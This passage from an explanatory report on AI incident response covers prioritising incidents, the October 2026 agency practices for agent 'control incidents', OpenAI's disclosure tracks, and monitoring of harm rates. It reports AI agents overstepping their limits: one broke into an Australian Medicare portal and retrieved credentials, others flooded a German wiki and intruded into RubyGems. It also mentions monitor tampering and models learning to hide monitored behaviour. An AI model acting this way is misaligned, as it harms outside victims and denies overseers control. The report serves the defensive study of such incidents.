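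The rule works because swapping any two neighbouring incidents that are out of order reduces the total, until no swap can improve it. For example, handling the booking agent before the billing assistant delays the billing work by two hours, which adds 200 to the total. The opposite order delays the booking work by ten hours, which adds 600. Schedulers call the method Smith's rule, after Wayne Smith, who proved it in 1956.

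The proof assumes that one team handles one incident at a time, that each incident does the same amount of harm every hour until the team finishes with it, and that finishing stops the harm. In practice, a team can sometimes stop the harm before it finishes the repair. Suppose the billing assistant needs ten hours of repair, but a half-hour rollback would stop the overcharging. The rollback's result is 100 / 0.5, or 200, so it now goes first. If the team rolls back the billing assistant, fixes the translation tool and the booking agent, and then repairs the billing assistant, the total harm falls from 1,415 to 260. Responders should therefore enter the time needed to stop the harm, which may be much shorter than the time needed to repair its cause.

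Exponential growth breaks the assumption of a constant hourly cost. Say one incident costs a steady 100 an hour, while another costs 40 an hour at noon but doubles every six hours. Each takes 12 hours to handle. The rule puts the steady one first, because 100 / 12 is more than 40 / 12:

| Order | Cost of the steady incident | Cost of the growing incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady one first, as the rule recommends | 1,200 | About 5,200 | About 6,400 |
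| Growing one first | 2,400 | About 1,000 | About 3,400 |

The rule fails because the growing incident does far more harm in its second 12 hours, about 350 an hour on average, than you would expect from its noon figure. If growth is fast, a team can instead forecast the total harm for each possible order and choose the order with the least. Three incidents can be handled in six orders and five in 120, few enough to compare in a spreadsheet. The forecast needs the same limits on growth as the forecast-harm scores described earlier.

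A team should also recalculate priorities when new incidents arrive. Otherwise, an incident that takes a long time to fix can wait indefinitely behind a stream of quicker ones, even as the harm it causes each hour increases.

### Severity or complexity

The scheduling rule needs estimates of harm and handling time, but some engineers doubt that rating harm during an incident is worth the effort. Dan Slimmon, an engineer who writes about incident response, argues in the blog post *Incident SEV scales are a waste of time* that early severity ratings take up time without giving responders the information they need. Slimmon would instead base the response on how complex the problem is.

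This is a good argument about how many people to call. If a chatbot goes offline for every customer and a known rollback will fix it in five minutes, the incident is severe but one engineer can handle it. If a lending model starts rejecting slightly more applicants from one region, the incident may look minor but need engineers, statisticians and lawyers for weeks. Under a severity scale, the larger team would go to the chatbot. Arguing about levels also takes time that responders could spend on containment. In the coffee-machine case, a 15-minute argument at noon adds 2.5 sick days.

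Complexity is a worse guide than severity to which incident a team should handle first. In the scheduling rule, complexity mostly affects handling time, so of two equally harmful incidents, the more complex one should usually wait. Without some estimate of harm, a team can't tell whether a simple fault is worth fixing before a complex one. People outside the team also need to know the severity, because legal deadlines depend on the kind of harm, not on how hard the fault is to fix.

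Some of the wasted time comes from vague scales. In the abstract for the QCon San Francisco talk *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?* (2026), the incident commander Em Ruppe asks whether teams argue about severity during an incident, and whether they know the difference between their levels. Ruppe also promises to help them find severities that "might actually work". One workable compromise is a provisional rating with two levels, based only on whether the harm could be serious and irreversible. The team can leave the full rating until after containment, when there is more time and better evidence.

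### The October 2026 practices for agents

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA recommended severity scoring as part of wider guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.

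The practices apply to a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on their task. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control incident need not harm anyone, so some would count only as hazards under the OECD's definitions. The coffee-machine case would probably not be a control incident, because a chatbot that gives bad advice hasn't compromised any limits.

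The definition also excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. According to Lebanon24, an expert at the security company BeyondTrust objects that investigators often don't know an agent's intent during an incident. They have an account, its permissions and a log of actions to work from. This makes incidents harder to classify, but it needn't delay containment, because an agent that is copying private files needs to be stopped whether or not an attacker prompted it.

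NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting criteria and severity scores in advance for control incidents and near misses, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Each organisation therefore has to design its own scale. The agencies also recommend a policy that links defined scenarios to responses, systems that enforce the policy automatically, and ways to block or terminate agents quickly.

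The Vanguard USA's conditions for a shutdown include unintended activity, failed controls, and monitor outages or tampering. Shutting down after an outage is an example of containment before confirmation. A broken monitor is not evidence that an agent has done anything wrong, but it means nobody would see if one had.

Operators should also shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Pausing similar agents helps against both common-cause spread and contagion, but pausing more agents disrupts more work, so operators need some idea of which similarities matter. If the incident required an internet connection, an agent that uses the same model but has no internet access may be safe to leave running.

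Revoking credentials matters because an agent can work through many services at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that isolating one computer may not stop such an agent. For example, if the agent has created its own access to a cloud account, disconnecting the machine it started on leaves that access open.

Before restarting the agents, operators should rebuild from verified versions, fix or report the weaknesses the agents exploited, and check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agents' recorded actions. A successful replay is good evidence that the controls catch that sequence of actions, but the agents might find another way out. The National Law Review adds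 that operators should document the risk they accept when they restart.

If an incident happens during training, a developer that simply trains the model against the behaviour its monitors caught could teach the model to hide that behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

These practices leave out most ordinary AI faults, and NIST's guidance for those is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a 14 May workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction in *AI Incident Management*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants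 warned that agent failures may move faster than people can respond. This is a strong reason to decide on automatic responses beforehand. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, which would cover the coffee-machine update.

### Whether the practices neglect outside victims

An agent that escapes from a test can damage organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that the October practices leave these organisations exposed. By the article's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training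 or evaluating an agent at the time.

The criticism is partly unfair, because NIST, NSA and CISA recommend channels for outsiders to report incidents, and note that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. They also want developers to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

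But a victim can't rely on being told in time. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, which would leave six days to save the evidence. Developers following the practices would also revoke only the credentials they control. If an agent stole a hospital's password, the hospital has to change it, and can't do so until it knows about the theft.

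The Mitiga executive recommends that potential victims list every agent with access to their systems, give each one its own short-lived credentials, and keep records that the agents can't alter. These steps would also help with triage, because a hospital that can match an agent to an account could cut off that account within minutes, without shutting down the whole system or waiting for the developer to explain what went wrong.

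### OpenAI's publication tracks

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, announced on 16 September 2026, sorts incidents for a different purpose, which is deciding when to tell the public about them. It covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then examine what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and place the case on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

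| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed limit |

Technical staff at OpenAI decide which flagged cases lead to a report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An employee whom they overrule can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that it may do so even before it starts correcting the behaviour.

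OpenAI's reporting tracks depend on how much investigation a case needs, so they follow complexity more than severity. The Hugging Face incident would have been on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Publishing complex cases later is defensible, because a detailed report on an unfixed weakness could help attackers and an early account of a complicated case is more likely to be wrong. But the public may then learn of the most serious cases last, unless OpenAI makes good use of initial notices. The first six reports included a case from October 2025, about 11 months before the reports came out.

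Containing incidents in the order set by the publication tracks would be dangerous. An agent that is breaking into a company's systems may need to be stopped within minutes, even if the public report takes months. A team that followed the tracks would start with the cases that are easiest to write up and leave that agent running.

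## Tracking harm across deployments

Stopping an agent or rolling back an update in one deployment doesn't show whether the same harm is growing in others. A supplier or an authority usually starts by counting reported incidents, but a count alone is a poor measure of that growth.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them, and how willing they are to report the harm:

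Reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot causes 100 harms in 1 million uses one year and 150 harms in 3 million uses the next. Total harm has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 100 to 50 per million uses. If people reported 10% of the harms in the first year and 20% in the second, perhaps because the chatbot had been in the news, reports would triple from 10 to 30. Anyone who saw only the reports would think the chatbot had become far more dangerous, although the risk per use had halved.

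The total number of people harmed shows how many need help, even if the average use has become safer. For a responder looking for a faulty update, the rate of harm per use is more useful, because growth in use alone doesn't raise it.

Database entries are an even poorer guide, since one entry can cover any number of harms. For example, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry for files and databases lost by users around the world.

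*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that the main gap in AI incident data is the number of uses. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Nobody keeps a register of deepfakes. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no one knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

Even with good data, someone has to choose what counts as a use. In a hospital, a use could be each model output, each clinician decision in response to an output, or each patient visit during which AI is running. If ten patients are harmed in 1,000 visits that involve 5,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate is 10 per 1,000 visits, 2 per 1,000 decisions or 0.05 per 1,000 outputs. Any of these rates can show a trend, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

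### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method that uses public data to compare harm and exposure from AI between two periods. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the coffee-machine incident, the question could be how many customers of the 2,000 shops (subject) who ask how to clean a coffee machine (opportunity) receive the bleach advice (risk event) in each six-hour period (timeframe).

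The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial or indirect sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the experts disagree or their range is wider than a hundredfold |

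The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum estimate of harm, since true harm can't be lower than the harm already recorded.

The trends in harm per use and in exposure determine the class:

| Class | Harm per use | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
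| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising | Monitor closely in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is unclear | | Collect better data |

The chatbot that caused 100 harms in the first year and 150 in the second would be classed as mitigating, even though it harmed more people. The class gives only the direction of change, so a responder who uses it to set priorities also needs the total harms.

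To allow for error, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means the analyst is 95% confident that the true figure lies between 2 million and 8 million. A program then draws thousands of random values from these ranges, classifies each combination and reports how often each class comes up. If either trend in a combination is within about 5% of zero, the program counts that combination as unclassifiable.

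### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. The risk event is therefore a bad response, and most such responses won't have led to an injury.

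No company or authority publishes this number, so this is a Tier 2 estimate. It starts with weekly US users of all chatbots, estimated at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. These figures are multiplied by OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and then by the share of responses that were undesired. That share, derived from OpenAI's publications, is set at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

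| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

The number of OECD entries rose almost tenfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by nearly half. Many of the entries repeated the same case or discussed the problem in general. The AI Incident Database had a similar problem. Its assessed count of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that described broad patterns.

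The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Recalculating from only those factors and the 5% band gives about 82% mitigating, 4% unclassifiable and 14% escalating, so the published tool apparently allows for additional uncertainty.

That extra caution seems right, because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of harmful responses. The fall in risk therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, applied to every company's chatbot. But even on the fairly pessimistic assumption that a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that hadn't improved at all, the share of harmful responses would still have dropped from 60% to about 42%.

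Comparing whole years is much less useful for fast-spreading incidents. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was released and rolled back within the second year of this case study, and it does not appear in the estimates. In principle, a supplier with its own logs could make the same comparison every six hours.

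Deliberate misuse is also hard to track, because attackers don't publish their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. The questions on cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable.

### News reports compared with mandatory reports

A large advantage of using ratios is that a database can capture only 1% of harms without distorting the trend, as long as it captures the same share in both periods. Checking whether news-based data capture a steady enough share of harms requires comparing them with a more complete record, such as California's reports on self-driving cars.

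Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapted methods from disease surveillance to AI. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases, where "endemic" means that a harm persists at a steady level:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported a case, though cases may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, with no sustained growth |
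| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incident rates are growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Cases continue, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Safeguards keep cases few and mild |

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total miles each year. Abraham and colleagues used the same rules to assign a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025, first from these reports and then from the AI Incident Database. The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months.

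Some agreement would occur by chance. Given how often each source produced each phase, chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value this close to 0 means that the database gave almost no information about the phase that the official reports showed. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had collisions in every month. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage didn't produce a significant correlation either. A separate method for detecting lasting shifts found five in California's data, only two of which also appeared in the database.

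The test is somewhat stricter than it looks because the database series seems to include Teslas under human supervision and some cars outside California, which the state's collision reports don't cover. The paper also counts 85 overlapping months, although its dates span 74. Correcting both problems would not make strong agreement likely.

Abraham and colleagues also read the individual reports and used their knowledge of the industry to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise withdrew. They conclude that experts can get more from the database than a formula can. That is plausible, but they already knew the history and didn't test an independent panel.

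Reporting delays make rapid growth hard to detect. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, but a few very late articles raise that average, and the fitted distribution implies a median of about 17 days. In the coffee-machine case, the update reaches every shop in about 34 hours. Deepfake reports since 2021 had a median delay of one day, but reach that doubles every six hours grows sixteenfold in that time.

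Adjusting the data helps more with slow trends. The number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the availability of tools, the shift appeared in March 2022. Their data ran to September 2025, though, so the analysis doesn't show that anyone could have spotted the shift at the time. They also measured availability indirectly, by how many users had starred eight deepfake projects on GitHub. McGregor (2026), a co-author of the paper, concluded in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at NIST's May workshop, that estimating current AI incidents from late reports is possible "but also super hard".

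A sudden cluster of news stories can still be a good reason to check better data, but a week with few stories is very weak evidence that nothing is spreading.

### Records that link one case to another

Better data would let an investigator connect a poisoned customer in one city with a chatbot log in another. That takes at least six kinds of record:

| Record | What it helps an investigator do | Who usually has it |
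|---|---|---|
| Model version | Match cases to an update | The developer, while a customer may know only the product's name |
| Shared components | Find other products with the same fault | Each supplier, for its own part of the chain |
| Agent identity | Follow one agent across several services | The agent's operator, while each service sees only an account or address |
| Time | Put actions and harms in order and measure speed | The developer for the action, the victim for the harm |
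| Affected parties | Warn people and count each of them once | Customers, hospitals and authorities |
| Common incident identifier | Combine reports about the same incident | Nobody, since each database issues its own numbers |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. These records would cover most of the first four rows. They usually wouldn't show who was hurt, because a chatbot log doesn't record what the customer does after the conversation, such as mixing the bleach.

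Gomez and colleagues call this split "detection asymmetry". The developer can often see the danger first but has the least incentive to report it. Each customer sees only its own cases, and an authority sees injuries without their cause. Pooling data across companies, with personal details removed, would close part of the gap.

Combining the records is also difficult. McGregor counted about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and dozens that track related problems such as software weaknesses, data breaches and threats to children. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event may count as a new incident.

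A common identifier would reduce such duplicates, but a case can belong to more than one incident. In the ten-incident test by Gomez and colleagues, the Russian influence cluster combined four entries from the AI Incident Database, and one of those four was also the source for the separate case of seeded training data. A workable system would therefore give each case and each suspected cause its own number, and let investigators add or remove links between them. For the coffee machines, every poisoning would keep its number even if the update turned out not to be responsible.

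### How long discovery and notification take

In the Australian Medicare breach, different organisations held the records. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal research agent a question about medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline below from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

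| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
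| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The 84-day gap mentioned earlier, which also appears in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, runs from the breach's date in the United States to the email's date in Australia. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

Of those 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach and 29 passed afterwards. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened only the second period, by about four weeks. Services Australia doesn't appear to have detected the intrusion on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* quotes a security researcher who considers the slow detection by both sides the main lesson of the case.

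OpenAI sent its email to an address for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better. An agreed emergency contact would have avoided some of the delay at very little cost.

OpenAI's account of the harm also changed. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). The later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its credentials. Notices therefore need version numbers and corrections.

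OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. It also found activity affecting three other Australian agencies, ranging from the use of an exposed access key to downloads of apparently public statistics. Each agency could have investigated its own logs without learning about the other three. OpenAI had the records to link the four cases but didn't look until a different victim had come forward.

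The delay from discovery to publication can be just as long. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the cases it published on 16 September 2026. The gaps were 38 days for a case found on 9 August, 69 days for one found on 9 July and 114 days for cases found on 25 May. ITPro quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. A count by publication date would show six new cases on one day, although they had built up over almost a year.

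Some cases become public only because the affected party kept records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers used the edit history of the German wiki mentioned earlier to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had posted there. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the activity went back to mid-May, and the company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems only after others had reported it.

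OpenAI appears so often here partly because it has published dates. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. A company that discloses nothing has no measurable delay, so ranking companies by these figures would penalise the more open ones.

### Alerts based on a tolerance

A company that monitors its own rate of harm can detect an incident without waiting for a victim or journalist to report it. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for standing conditions, but it also suits sudden faults because it raises an alert whenever the rate changes by more than an agreed amount. The idea comes from finance, where banks compare fraud losses with their usual level, but no AI incident framework has adopted it yet.

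Suppose a companion chatbot has 1 million conversations a day, of which about 50 normally contain a harmful answer. The number varies by chance. If harmful answers occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7. A limit three standard deviations above the average is 71, and chance alone would exceed it less than once a year. Now a fault adds five harmful answers on the first day and doubles daily:

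| Day | Usual harmful answers | Added by the fault | Total | Alert at a limit of 71? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | No |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 | No |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 70 | No |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 90 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 130 | Yes |

Real harms often cluster, which makes large swings more common. In the data that Abraham and colleagues studied, the variance was 12 to 14 times the average, whereas the two would be equal if the events were independent. If the chatbot's harmful answers clustered as much, the limit would have to rise to about 123 to avoid constant false alarms, and the alert would come on day 5.

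The limit must also scale with the number of conversations. If conversations doubled to 2 million with no fault, the company should expect 100 harmful answers, so a fixed limit of 71 would raise a false alarm. A separate alert on the total number of harmful answers can catch growth that a rate does not show.

Daily checks are too slow for a fault that doubles every six hours, but hourly checks are more prone to false alarms. The chatbot averages only about two harmful answers an hour, so chance has a larger effect on each hourly count. An alert set at seven an hour, more than three times the average, would still go off by mistake about once a week. That may be acceptable if the alert only prompts an engineer to look, but not if it shuts the chatbot down.

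Splitting the count by model version can give a much earlier warning. Suppose 2% of conversations run on an updated version that gives harmful answers ten times as often. The daily total rises only from 50 to 59, well within the limit. But the updated version alone produces about ten harmful answers, where one would be normal. If the update were no worse than the old version, the chance of a count that high would be less than one in a million. In a staged rollout, separate counts could reveal a fault while most customers still have the old version.

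### Privacy, secrecy and missing baselines

This kind of monitoring requires a person or a program to examine private conversations, some of them about suicide or illness. A company can limit the intrusion by sharing only daily counts for each type of harm and model version. An authority could then detect a jump in the counts, but it couldn't tell whether two companies had counted the same person, or whether either had classified the conversations correctly. Letting an independent auditor check a small sample in confidence would be a reasonable compromise.

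Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. Companies guard their usage figures because rivals could learn from them, and McGregor points out that safety data can also become evidence in product-liability cases. A company could share its current rate as a multiple of its usual one, such as 1.8, without revealing how many customers it has. But to set priorities, an authority also needs to know whether that means 90 harms a day or 90,000. Self-driving companies already report their mileage to California, so competition doesn't rule out sharing exposure data.

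The lack of reliable baselines is the hardest problem. OpenAI measures possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic measures potential for disempowerment, so nobody can combine or compare their figures. Both companies have published occasional studies rather than continuous data. Gomez and colleagues therefore want common definitions first, then continuous monitoring, and finally tolerances. Otherwise, each developer will decide for itself what counts as normal.

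The choice of baseline can hide a gradual increase in harm. If a company compares each month only with the one before, harm that grows by 5% a month never triggers a 40% limit, yet it doubles in just over 14 months. Anthropic's measure increased between late 2024 and late 2025, according to Gomez and colleagues, so a baseline from late 2025 would treat the increase as normal. A fixed reference period avoids this, as long as the company also records any change in how it detects harm. The company also shouldn't treat a baseline as a judgement about what is acceptable, because fifty harmful answers a day may be normal for a chatbot and still be far too many.

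A new model has no history, but a company can run it beside the old one and compare their rates on similar conversations. A crude baseline is enough to detect some changes. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in the ten years before OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, so almost any limit would have triggered an alarm if somebody had been monitoring the wiki.
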